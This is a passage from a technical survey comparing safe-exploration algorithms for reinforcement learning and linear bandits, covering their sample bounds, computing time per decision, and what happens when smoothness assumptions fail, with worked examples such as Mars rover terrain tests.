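With early stopping at 100 steps, the theorem guarantees very little. The real shortfall is probably much smaller than the bound allows, because the agent keeps learning about reward in the second step and the formula doesn't count that learning. Early stopping clearly helped on the Mars terrain, but the theorem doesn't establish that it loses no reward.

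### Does a goal lower the worst case?

Prajapat and colleagues proved bounds for two versions of their method for unknown dynamics. One explores everything it safely can, and the other, SageDynX, explores only as far as its task requires. Both have the same worst-case limit on the number of model updates, n\*, the largest whole number for which

n\* / (β Γ) ≤ C₁ / ε_c².

Here ε_c is the minimum uncertainty at which a measurement counts as informative, and C₁ depends on the noise and the planning horizon. The total number of steps is at most n\* times the planning horizon.

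SageDynX's worst-case sample bound is no better because its task may still require it to learn everything, just as the goal-directed agent surveys the whole corridor when any unseen cell might give a reward of 2 per step.

This bound has no factor for the number of reachable states. The proof uses the total information Γ to bound the number of informative measurements across all states together, which avoids the repeated counting in the bounds for StageOpt and SNO-MDP. This improvement in the proof benefits the version that explores everything just as much. However, Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon when small errors in the state can grow from step to step.

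#### A lower bound for every design

Prajapat and colleagues also proved a lower bound, using a special case in which the next state depends only on the action, plus noise, and the reward equals the next state. Finding the best action then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy readings, a problem that already had a lower bound. The argument does not involve hazards, so the bound applies to two-stage, joint and goal-directed methods.

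For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, the two bounds grow as follows, where n is the number of state variables:

- No algorithm can always succeed with fewer than about (1/ε²) (log 1/ε)^(n/2) samples.
- SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²) (log 1/ε)^(2n).

The upper and lower bounds differ only in the power of a logarithm, so Prajapat and colleagues call the method close to optimal for this kernel. But at ε = 0.01, where the logarithm is 4.6, the upper bound is about 100 times the lower one for two state variables and more than 900,000 times for the drone's six, ignoring constant factors. The gap is even wider for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions.

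The joint methods of 2026 have the same 1/ε² dependence, apart from any growth in Γ. SOOPER's regret bound implies that the average loss falls below ε after about Γ⁷/ε² episodes, compared with SBSRL's bound of about Γ³/ε².

#### Savings that depend on the problem

Prajapat and colleagues note that tighter upper bounds may hold for particular classes of problem. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) gives an example of such a bound for finding the best safe option. The number of samples needed to rule out an unsafe option depends on how far its reward falls below the best or how far its safety falls short of the limit, whichever is larger.

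Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so that detecting a gap takes roughly 1/gap² readings. An option misses the safety limit by 0.05, and its reward is 0.5 below the best. An agent that learns safety and reward together can reject the option after about 4 readings, because its reward is too low. An agent that completes its safety map first needs about 400 readings to show that the option is unsafe. If the option's reward were only 0.05 below the best, both agents would need about 400.

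The formula comes from a lower bound for a learner that is told the best option and only has to verify it. A learner without that information will usually need more samples. Methods for this identification problem also often allow some unsafe trials, so the saving may be smaller for an agent that must stay safe throughout.

### Linear bandits: a difference in the rate

Linear bandits are the clearest case where separate learning appears to need more samples. In these problems the agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, and its choice doesn't affect which actions are available next. Each action is a list of d numbers, x, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, θ·x, with unknown weights θ. Safety is measured by another weighted sum, which must stay below a limit in every round.

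Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, proposed Safe-LUCB, a two-phase algorithm. For the first T′ rounds, it plays random actions from a small set known to be safe. After that, it considers only actions that are safe under every plausible set of weights, and plays the one that looks best under optimistic estimates. The set of actions certified as safe can keep growing during this second phase.

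The regret depends on the *safety gap*, the slack that the best safe action leaves below the limit. If the gap is positive and the agent knows its size, a short first phase is enough to certify the best action. Halving the gap makes the required phase about four times as long, but its length grows only logarithmically with T. The regret is then of order T^(1/2), ignoring logarithms, the same as without a safety constraint.

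If the gap is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and no finite number of readings will certify it. The agent must settle for a certified action nearby. After T′ random rounds, its error about safety is roughly 1/√T′, and in the worst case it loses about that much in each later round. Ignoring constants, the total regret is

T′ + T/√T′.

Over a million rounds, the regret is about 33,000 if the first phase lasts 1,000 rounds, 20,000 if it lasts 10,000, and 103,000 if it lasts 100,000. For T rounds, the best first-phase length and the resulting regret are both of order T^(2/3). When T is a million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas T^(1/2) is only 1,000. The T^(2/3) rate also applies when the agent doesn't know the gap.

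In one of Amani and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm did much worse without the first phase, so dropping it isn't an obvious remedy. They also tried a heuristic that estimates the gap during the first phase and ends the phase once it is long enough for that estimate. The heuristic improved on the fixed schedule in a simulation, but has no better worst-case guarantee.

#### Algorithms without an exploration phase

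Several later algorithms have no separate phase and achieve regret of order T^(1/2) even when the safety gap is zero. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) proposed Safe-LTS in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*. In every round, Safe-LTS draws random reward weights near its current estimate and plays the certified action that would be best if those weights were correct. Its regret is of order d^(3/2) T^(1/2). Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) reduced this to d T^(1/2) with ROFUL, in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*. ROFUL uses the optimistic safe set to choose a direction, then goes as far in that direction as the pessimistic set allows.

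These algorithms may not yet have certified the best action as safe. The proof in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) handles this by mixing the best action with one already known to be safe. Suppose the limit on cost is 1, the safe action costs 0.5, and the best action could cost as much as 1.25. Playing the best action two-thirds of the time and the safe one otherwise has an expected cost of at most 1. If more readings lower the upper bound from 1.25 to 1.05, the share of the best action can rise to 91 per cent. The loss from mixing therefore shrinks as the agent learns, without a separate learning phase.

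For the agent to prefer such mixtures, its estimates of reward must be sufficiently optimistic. In that proof, the factors α_r and α_c, which widen the bounds on reward and cost, must satisfy

1 + α_c ≤ (margin of the safe action) × (α_r − 1).

With α_c = 1, a margin of 0.5 requires α_r to be at least 5, and a margin of 0.1 requires at least 21. An agent whose known safe action is close to the limit must therefore explore much more aggressively among the actions it has certified as safe.

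The mixture satisfies the constraint only on average, since in any one round the agent may play the action that violates it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) distinguishes this on-average version from later ones, including that of Hutchinson and colleagues, in which the constraint holds in every round with high probability. When the set of actions has no gaps between the safe action and the best one, the agent can play an action partway between them instead of randomising.

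#### The algorithms receive different information

The algorithms solve different problems, so comparing their regret bounds does not establish that the exploration phase raises regret from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3). Moradipari and colleagues nonetheless list better worst-case regret among the advantages of Safe-LTS.

In Safe-LTS and ROFUL, the agent gets a noisy reading of the constraint after every action, so repeating an action teaches it about both the action's reward and its safety. Amani and colleagues' agent observes only the loss μ·x, not the constraint. It has to infer safety from the loss, using the fact that the constraint μ·Bx depends on the same weights μ through a known matrix B.

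For example, suppose each action is a pair of numbers and B swaps them. The action (1, 0) then has a loss of μ₁, but its safety depends on μ₂. The agent could play it a million times and learn μ₁ almost perfectly without learning anything more about whether the action is safe. Random exploration avoids this problem by covering every direction, but an agent that concentrates on low-loss actions may never explore some of them.

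*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) studies bandits whose reward must stay above a threshold, so each reward observation also gives information about safety. Its algorithm combines known safe actions with exploratory ones and achieves regret of order T^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. The feedback a learner receives therefore seems to matter more than whether it learns safety and reward separately or together.

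The T^(2/3) rate may also be partly due to the proof. Amani and colleagues found it hard to prove how much the agent learns in the second phase, because later actions depend on earlier results. Their bound on the regret added by the safety constraint therefore counts only what the agent learned in the first phase. They left open whether a better rate is possible in their setting, and the algorithms that measure the constraint directly don't answer this.

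A phase change can even help. When the best direction pays clearly more than any other, by a known amount Δ, Hutchinson and colleagues run ROFUL only until it has identified that direction. The regret is then of order d²/Δ + T^(1/2). With d = 20, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 5,000, compared with 20,000 for d T^(1/2). (Δ here is a gap in reward, unlike Amani and colleagues' safety gap.)

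### The price of zero violation

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) compares algorithms that must never break the constraint with ones that may break it occasionally. It measures violation by adding up only the amounts by which actions exceed the limit, so an agent can't offset a dangerous round by being cautious in another.

Zero violation is possible only if the agent already knows a safe action. The regret then has an extra factor of

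1 + (reward gap of the safe action) / (its safety margin).

If the safe action's reward is 0.5 lower than the best action's, the factor is 2 when the safe action has a margin of 0.5 and 11 when the margin is 0.05. An agent whose only safe action lies close to the limit has little room to test other actions, so it learns slowly. The regret still grows as T^(1/2), whatever the factor.

If some violation is acceptable, the agent doesn't need to know a safe action in advance, and the factor disappears. Gangrade and Saligrama's R-COLTS algorithm keeps both regret and total violation to order d^(3/2) T^(1/2), provided that a safe action exists. No algorithm can make both grow much more slowly with T, because the larger of regret and total violation must grow at least as fast as T^(1/2).

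Another of their algorithms, E-COLTS, mixes in a little forced exploration. This adds a term of order d/Γ⁴ to the regret, where Γ is now the safety margin of the safest usable action. d/Γ⁴ is 16d for a margin of 0.5 and 160,000d for a margin of 0.05. The term doesn't grow with T, so it can be a large part of the regret in a short run but a negligible part in a long one.

### Tables of states, without smoothness

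In a *tabular* problem, the agent has a finite list of S states and A actions and learns about each entry separately, so it can't infer the safety of one state from its neighbour. It also can't take an action halfway between two others, which rules out the scaling that ROFUL relies on.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) analysed a joint method and a separate one in the same tabular setting. The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, so T = HK steps in total. It has no safe seed, so it can find out that a state is unsafe only by entering it. Zero violation is therefore impossible, and the aim is to limit total violation.

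The joint algorithm, SUCBVI, treats states as safe until data indicate otherwise. It works backwards from the states it has estimated to be unsafe and marks any state where every action might lead to danger. It then plans for the highest reward, using only actions that avoid marked states where such actions exist. The separate algorithm, SRF-UCRL, marks states in the same way but receives no reward while exploring, an approach called *reward-free exploration*. It follows the policy with the greatest uncertainty until its model is accurate enough to plan for any reward function.

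#### Comparing the two

SUCBVI's regret is of order √(H²SAT), according to the theorem (the abstract has H³ in place of H²). The average loss per episode therefore falls to ε after about

H³SA / ε²

episodes. SRF-UCRL needs about

(S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²) (S + log 1/δ)

episodes before it can plan. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, these come to 8 million and 2 billion, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The separate method's limit is about 250 times higher.

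Some of this gap probably comes from the analysis. A later proof removed a factor of H from the bound for reward-free exploration without safety constraints, and Xiong and colleagues believe a similar improvement would work for their bound. Removing this factor from the larger term would reduce the 2 billion to about 240 million, or 30 times the joint figure.

SUCBVI learns one task, whereas SRF-UCRL explores once and can then produce a near-optimal policy for any reward function the designer supplies, with a guarantee that the policy's expected violation is at most ε. On the improved figure, exploring once would take fewer samples than learning each task separately if the agent had more than about 30 tasks. For a single task, the worst-case bound is lower when the agent uses the reward from the start.

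Safety adds little to the sample complexity of reward-free exploration. It accounts for the S²AH²/ε term, which is 2 per cent of the total in the example. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) reached a similar conclusion about their algorithm SWEET in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. SWEET keeps expected violation at zero during exploration, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it needs a safe baseline policy and observes the true costs without noise. The reward-free method of Miryoosefi and Jin (2022) applies the safety constraint only after exploration.

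#### How much violation?

Both of Xiong and colleagues' algorithms limit total violation to order √(ST) + S²AH². The second term covers moves with outcomes the agent hasn't seen before. There can be at most S²AH of these, each affecting up to H steps. In the example, this allows the equivalent of 160,000 steps of maximum violation, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not on Mars.

Xiong and colleagues proved that, without a safe seed or smoothness, any algorithm with reasonably low regret on every problem must incur violation of order √(ST) on some problem. They also constructed a set of problems that an algorithm could learn with regret well below √T if there were no safety constraint. With the constraint, any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than T must have regret of order √(HST) on at least one of them. The extra regret comes from the safety constraint itself, and both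 separate and joint methods incur it.

#### Limits on expected cost

Many tabular algorithms limit the expected total cost of an episode instead. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) used optimistic estimates to explore and optimise jointly, but did not guarantee safety during training. OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues, 2021) and DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2021) combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, with the aim of keeping expected cost within the limit in every episode.

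Xiong et al. give the regret of the algorithms by Efroni et al. and Liu et al. as order √(H³S³AT). This is S√H times the regret of SUCBVI, or 63 times in the example. The two figures are directly comparable only when the constraint never binds, because otherwise an expected budget and a limit on every state define different best policies.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. In the linear rows, the rate is the regret over T rounds.

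| Setting | Design | Guarantee | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel on a map | Two-stage (SNO-MDP) | Safe throughout, near-optimal after mapping | \|R\| D β Γ / ε² steps | Safe seed, smooth safety function, known moves |
| Free choice of options | Two-stage (StageOpt) | Safe throughout, near-best final option | \|R\| β² Γ / ε² + β² Γ / ζ² readings | Safe seed, smooth safety function |
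| Free choice of options | Joint (SafeOpt) | Safe throughout, near-best final option | \|R\| β Γ / ε² readings | Safe seed, smooth function for both safety and reward |
| Unknown dynamics | Goal-directed (SageDynX) | Safe throughout, near-optimal final policy | β Γ / ε_c² model updates | Known reward and constraints, accurate model inside the safe set |
| Linear, constraint never observed | Exploration phase first (Safe-LUCB) | Safe in every round | T^(2/3), or T^(1/2) with a known positive safety gap | Constraint depends on the same weights as the loss |
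| Linear, constraint measured | Joint (ROFUL) | Safe in every round | d T^(1/2) | Noisy safety reading each round, actions can be scaled down |
| Linear, some violation allowed | Joint (R-COLTS) | Limited total violation | d^(3/2) T^(1/2) for regret and for violation | Some safe action exists |
| Tabular, limit on every state | Joint (SUCBVI) | Limited total violation | Regret √(H²SAT) | Some policy avoids all unsafe states |
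| Tabular, limit on every state | Reward-free exploration, then planning (SRF-UCRL) | Limited total violation, near-optimal policy for any reward | H⁴SA (S + log 1/δ) / ε² episodes for small ε | Some policy avoids all unsafe states |
| Tabular, limit on expected cost | Joint (OptPess-LP) | Zero violation of the expected budget | Regret √(H³S³AT) | Safety counted per episode, on average |

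## Computing time per decision

Sample bounds count steps and readings but not the computing time between them. A method that needs few readings may need a lot of computing for each one, and a robot often can't move until it has finished calculating.

### What the agent computes at each step

Between one reading and the next, an agent with a Gaussian process updates its model, recomputes its safe sets and plans its next move.

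Updating the model is the step whose computing time grows fastest as readings accumulate. The formulas for the prediction and its variance contain the inverse of K + ω²I, a matrix with one row and one column for each reading. For n readings, the standard inversion method clears the n columns one at a time, and clearing each column can change all n × n entries. The work therefore grows as n³, so ten times as many readings take about 1,000 times as long.

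*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) lists the computing time for each step separately. Fitting the kernel's settings to the data takes order n³ operations for each combination tried. If the settings stay fixed, the agent can keep a partly solved version of the table and add a row and a column for each new reading, which takes order n². A prediction at one point takes order n. Over a whole run, the updates still add up to order n³, because 1² + 2² + … + n² is about n³/3. An agent that starts from scratch after every reading needs order n⁴ in total, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the computing by 16 instead of 8.

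The time needed to recompute the safe sets depends on the number of states, because the agent must update the bounds in every state, check the Lipschitz condition between pairs of states, and search for safe routes in and out. A 40 by 40 grid has 2.6 million pairs, although the agent can skip those too far apart to matter. SafeOpt has the same difficulty with combinations of controller settings, since three settings with 100 values each give a million combinations.

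Planning on a map usually means value iteration, which revisits every state and action in each sweep. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by γ, so reducing the error to a hundredth takes 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and about 460 with γ = 0.99. With 1,600 states and five actions, that is about 350,000 calculations for γ = 0.9 and 3.7 million for γ = 0.99. These totals don't depend on how many readings the agent has taken.

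### Which parts does each design repeat?

| Method | Safety model and safe sets | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, while mapping | Updated for each new target | Shortest path to the next expander |
| SNO-MDP with ES², while mapping | Updated for each new target | The same path, plus value iteration over the optimistic safe set |
| SNO-MDP, after mapping | Frozen | Value iteration at every step |
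| SafeExpOpt-MDP | Updated at every step | Two value iterations at every step |
| SageDynX | Updated after each informative measurement | Optimistic, pessimistic and exploration problems for each update |

A two-stage agent saves computing in its second stage because it can drop the safety model, though its reward model still grows with every reading. A joint agent has to keep updating its safe sets throughout. Moldovan and Abbeel found that planning with their safety condition took little more computing than planning in a known MDP, but the agent has to replan after every step because each step changes what it knows.

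Goal-directed tests such as ES² add a planning problem to each check. They can still reduce total computing time, because an agent that stops mapping early takes fewer readings. By the n³/3 rule, halving the number of readings cuts the work on model updates to an eighth.

### CoLSAFE-MDP: a cheaper estimate

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, kept the two stages of SNO-MDP but replaced the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings:

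ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the reading from state sᵢ and K(s, sᵢ) is its weight, which is zero if sᵢ is further from s than the bandwidth λ. In the experiments, all readings within the bandwidth had the same weight, so the estimate was a plain average.

Each cell of the map stores running totals, so the agent never needs to revisit old readings. Suppose three readings near a cell add up to 18, which gives an estimate of 6. A fourth reading of 10 raises the total to 28 and the estimate to 7. The agent updates only the cells within the bandwidth of the new reading, so an update takes as long after 10,000 readings as after 10. It still has to recompute its safe sets and plan.

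With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward and safety values are within b(s) of their estimates in every state and at every step, where

b(s) = Lλ + (σ/κ) √(1 + ν) √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + ν) / δ)).

σ is the noise level and |S| the number of states. κ is the sum of the weights of the nearby readings and ν the sum of their squares, so with equal weights of 1, both are simply the number of nearby readings. The second term allows for noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The first term, Lλ, allows for the difference between a cell and the neighbours whose readings go into its average. More readings never reduce it.

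In the first stage, the agent chooses its targets as in SNO-MDP, except that it goes to the most uncertain certified state if there are no expanders. The stage ends when every certified state has an interval no wider than 2b̄, where b̄ is chosen by the designer and must be greater than Lλ. SNO-MDP's basic stopping rule checks only the expanders, so CoLSAFE-MDP may need extra readings in the interior of the safe region.

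#### How long, and how close to the best policy?

Let N be the number of nearby readings that reduces b(s) to b̄. Once the agent has visited a target N times, that state's interval is narrow enough and the agent won't choose it again while mapping. It therefore makes at most |S|N trips. If no trip is longer than D steps, mapping takes at most

D|S|N steps.

Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 20 by 20 grid with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. For a target b̄ of 0.1, the formula gives N = 97. With D = 38, the limit is 38 × 400 × 97, or about 1.5 million steps. The agent should need far fewer because each reading also counts towards the neighbouring cells.

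The theorem guarantees that the final policy's value is within 2b̄/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's. Since b̄ must be above 0.08, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves a margin above 0.16/0.01 = 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100. The formulas give these values for the 20 by 20 grid:

| Nearby readings for every cell | b(s) | Value margin, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
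| 1 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 17 |
| Unlimited | 0.08 | 16 |

Changing the discount factor can't bring the margin below 16 per cent of the largest possible value, because both grow with 1/(1 − γ). Halving the bandwidth would halve this minimum, but each reading would then give information about fewer cells.

### CoLSAFE-MDP against SNO-MDP

On the synthetic grid, CoLSAFE-MDP's running time hardly changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while the running time of SNO-MDP with ES² rose steeply. Both algorithms found similarly high rewards without a safety violation. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations, which Murali and colleagues accept in exchange for faster computation.

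Another test of both algorithms used a 40 by 40 grid of real Mars terrain with random rewards. Slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the grid.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Exploitation time | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward during exploitation | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Certified states, as published | 1,979 | 674 |
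| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

Exploration was nearly 14 times faster with CoLSAFE-MDP than with SNO-MDP, but the whole run was only 2.4 times faster. Exploitation took 98 per cent of CoLSAFE-MDP's total time, probably because the agent keeps repeating value iteration, which a faster estimator does not speed up. The difference in exploration time is also not due to the estimator alone, because SNO-MDP had to solve the ES² planning problem at each check and CoLSAFE-MDP has no such test. The published times don't separate planning from model updates.

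The figure of 1,979 certified states cannot be a count of cells on this map, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells. If a sixth are unsafe, only about 1,333 are safe. Murali and colleagues don't explain the figure, but they use it to claim that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP. If SNO-MDP's count of 674 is correct, the ratio can't be much above two unless CoLSAFE-MDP certified unsafe cells. SNO-MDP's lower reward is more concerning than its smaller safe set, which is not a failure in itself because ES² stops mapping early on purpose.

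That result comes from a rerun by Murali and colleagues, who say they could reproduce SNO-MDP's results only with settings different from the published ones. Their rerun had one safety violation on Mars terrain, where Wachi and Sui's original experiment had none. However, the original experiment used a smaller grid, a lower slope limit and a lower discount factor. Its Gaussian process also predicted elevation, while the one in the rerun predicted safety directly. The violation therefore doesn't contradict the original result, though it does suggest that SNO-MDP needs careful tuning for each map.

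### An hour for one suggestion

CoLSAFE-MDP builds on CoLSafe, an algorithm for problems where the agent can try any certified option next. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoLSafe, which replaces the Gaussian process in SafeOpt with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. CoLSafe keeps SafeOpt's rule for choosing options, which makes the comparison cleaner.

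Baumann and colleagues used both algorithms to tune the controller of a simulated seven-joint robot arm, which had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. By the last of 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to suggest the next settings, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt eventually certified a larger set, which is more likely to contain the best settings. They recommend SafeOpt when there are few settings to tune and plenty of computing power, and CoLSafe for small onboard processors or problems with more settings.

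On a real robot arm, CoLSafe improved the reward in fewer trials than SafeOpt, without any failures. An estimator that takes less computing time therefore doesn't always need more samples to make early progress, although Baumann and colleagues caution that the speed of exploration depends on the kernels and settings.

### Faster models with error bounds

Jagdt and colleagues speed up the Gaussian process itself by approximating its kernel with M fixed waves. The model then learns only M weights, however many readings it receives. Adding a reading takes on the order of M² operations instead of n², where n is the number of readings. With 10,000 readings and 500 waves, that is 250,000 operations instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

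Fast approximations are common, but according to Jagdt and colleagues, earlier ones lacked an error bound that holds at every point simultaneously, which safe control requires. Their approximation has such a bound, obtained by widening the usual interval to allow for the waves that the approximation leaves out. In tests on a simulated pendulum, the approximate model explored about as well as the full one, and its computing time barely changed as the data grew. With few readings, the full model can be faster. The number of waves can also grow quickly with the number of inputs, and the pendulum model had only three inputs.

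Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, avoided the problem by predicting reward and safety from d sensor features, such as distances to hazards. Most of the computation for their bounds is of order d³, regardless of the number of readings or states, and d was 5 in their grid tests. Their method finished in a reasonable time on a 150 by 150 grid, while the two-stage Gaussian process method did not. It works only if the sensor features determine safety.

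SageDynX shows that a goal-directed method can run fast enough to control a moving vehicle. Prajapat and colleagues report that computing one control sequence for the simulated car took an average of 32 milliseconds (standard deviation 7.7) on a laptop-class processor and graphics card. They kept the problem small by planning over a limited horizon, checking a finite sample of plausible dynamics and considering only simple policies. If the optimistic, pessimistic and exploration problems each took 32 milliseconds, a full round would take about a tenth of a second.

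### Are samples or processor time scarcer?

Which method finishes sooner overall depends mainly on how long each trial takes. Suppose method A needs 300 trials with 10 seconds of computing for each, and method B needs 900 trials with 0.1 seconds for each. If a trial takes 1 second, A needs 55 minutes and B about 17. If a trial takes a minute, A needs 5.8 hours and B about 15. The two methods take the same total time when a trial takes just under 5 seconds.

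B is the better choice in a simulator, where steps take almost no time and crashes do no harm. Processor time is also scarce in fast control. The race car in the SOOPER experiments received 60 commands a second, which leaves 17 milliseconds for each unless the controller plans several commands at once. Long proofs about neural policies are less of a problem because engineers can usually run them before deployment or between training updates.

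Samples are much scarcer with patients. The spinal cord patient averaged about eight gripping trials a day, and each trial tires the patient and carries some risk. A few minutes of computing between trials would therefore be worthwhile if it avoided some of them.

Murali and colleagues motivate their work with a rover that has little onboard computing power. If its processor were 100 times slower than the computer in their Mars test, a full run would take about 2.4 hours of computing with SNO-MDP and about an hour with CoLSAFE-MDP. For a rover that covers less than 100 metres a day, a few extra trips between measurements could easily take longer than the 1.4 hours saved.

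## When the assumptions behind a certificate fail

The guarantees in earlier sections depend on conditions that often don't hold for real robots and patients. The designer must know how smooth the safety function is. Most methods also assume that the agent knows where its moves lead or can reset before each trial, that hazards don't change, and that a chain of safe steps connects the seed to the best option. Two-stage, joint and goal-directed methods share most of these conditions, but the failure of a condition may affect some of them more than others.

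### Smoothness that the designer has to guess

Gaussian process bounds are valid only if the designer supplies a limit B on the *norm* of the safety function, a number that grows with the function's size and roughness as judged by the chosen kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend bounds that lie w standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

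w = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. K, I and δ are defined as before. Each extra unit of B widens the bounds by one standard deviation on each side. In the earlier rover example, the model predicted g = 8 with a standard deviation of 1. At two standard deviations the lower bound is 6, but with B = 10 it falls below −2, so the rover cannot certify even the square it is standing on.

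Nobody has a reliable way to derive B from practical knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a fixed width instead, such as two, three or four standard deviations. They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function for 20 iterations. Performance is the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold that the recommended option achieves:

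| Bounds | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The accepted chance of failure was 1 per cent. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate across functions was below that, but the guarantee should hold for each function, and on the worst function, more than an eighth of the runs were unsafe. The correct value of B prevented every violation, but it also stopped almost a third of the runs before they began.

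#### Two repairs

LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row, is Fiedler and colleagues' own repair. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose where to measure, but certifies options from the raw readings. If a reading y at option s′ has an error of at most E, the agent can certify s whenever

y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

If the rover measures a slope of 7 degrees with an error of at most 1 degree, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, it can certify ground up to 3 metres away. This certificate holds with certainty, not just with high probability, however wrong the Gaussian process is. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies the approach to problems with several safety constraints.

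The designer must still know L and E. As *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out, LoSBO replaces one assumed limit with another. L at least has a physical meaning that an engineer can judge, but estimating L from data would take trials that must already be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best safe option. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

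Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B from the readings instead. Their algorithm draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data, computes the norm of each, and takes one of the largest as B. The random functions vary less as readings accumulate, so the estimate becomes tighter. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two of them.

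With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99). It also assumes that the norm of the real function behaves like another draw from the same random process, which nobody can check. The method still did better than guessing a bound, B, on the norm. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the best option in time with B = 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found it. The new algorithm also tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 trials without a failure.

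*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) draws the stricter conclusion that designers cannot currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on a bound on the norm.

#### A kernel of the wrong shape

The kernel itself can also be unsuitable. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, modelled a simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. Intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of the test points contained 34 per cent with the popular squared exponential kernel and 100 per cent with a quadratic kernel. The squared exponential kernel still explained 91 per cent of the variation, so a designer who checked only prediction accuracy might not have noticed the problem.

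More data can fix poor coverage. In Tonini and colleagues' main run, coverage was 37 per cent with up to 700 training points and 100 per cent from 1,000 onwards. They observed no violations, but an agent that had frozen its safe set after 700 points would have relied on the poor intervals from then on. They suggest testing the intervals on held-out data and widening them until they cover the stated share of it.

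#### Does the schedule matter?

An agent that verifies safety while optimising reward will not necessarily correct a wrong certificate. SafeOpt's confidence intervals never widen, as Baumann and colleagues note, so later data cannot correct one that was too narrow. An agent benefits from continued learning only if it recomputes its bounds and is allowed to withdraw certificates.

The number of borderline certificates probably matters more. If one in 50 is wrong, independently of the others, an agent that uses 100 of them to complete a map has an 87 per cent chance of relying on at least one wrong one, compared with 18 per cent for a goal-directed agent that uses ten. Complete mapping is therefore riskier when the designer has misjudged smoothness. This applies equally to SafeOpt and StageOpt because both eventually measure at every expander.

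Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt and its variants, and Tokmak and colleagues compared their method only with SafeOpt, so neither study shows whether StageOpt would do better or worse. Both repairs could be used with either interleaved or two-stage methods. The single violation in Murali and colleagues' rerun of SNO-MDP shows that two-stage methods can also violate safety constraints when their settings are unsuitable.

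### Moves with random or unknown outcomes

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and GoOSE assume that every move ends where the agent intended. If a rover skids, that assumption fails, which can invalidate the safety certificate for both the route to a measurement and the route home.

Shinde and colleagues therefore changed the returnability test. Their algorithm keeps a square only if the rover has an action there that might bring it closer to home and cannot take it off the safe ground. It then removes any square from which a skid could lead to a removed square, and repeats this until nothing changes. The rover eventually gets home with probability one from any remaining square.

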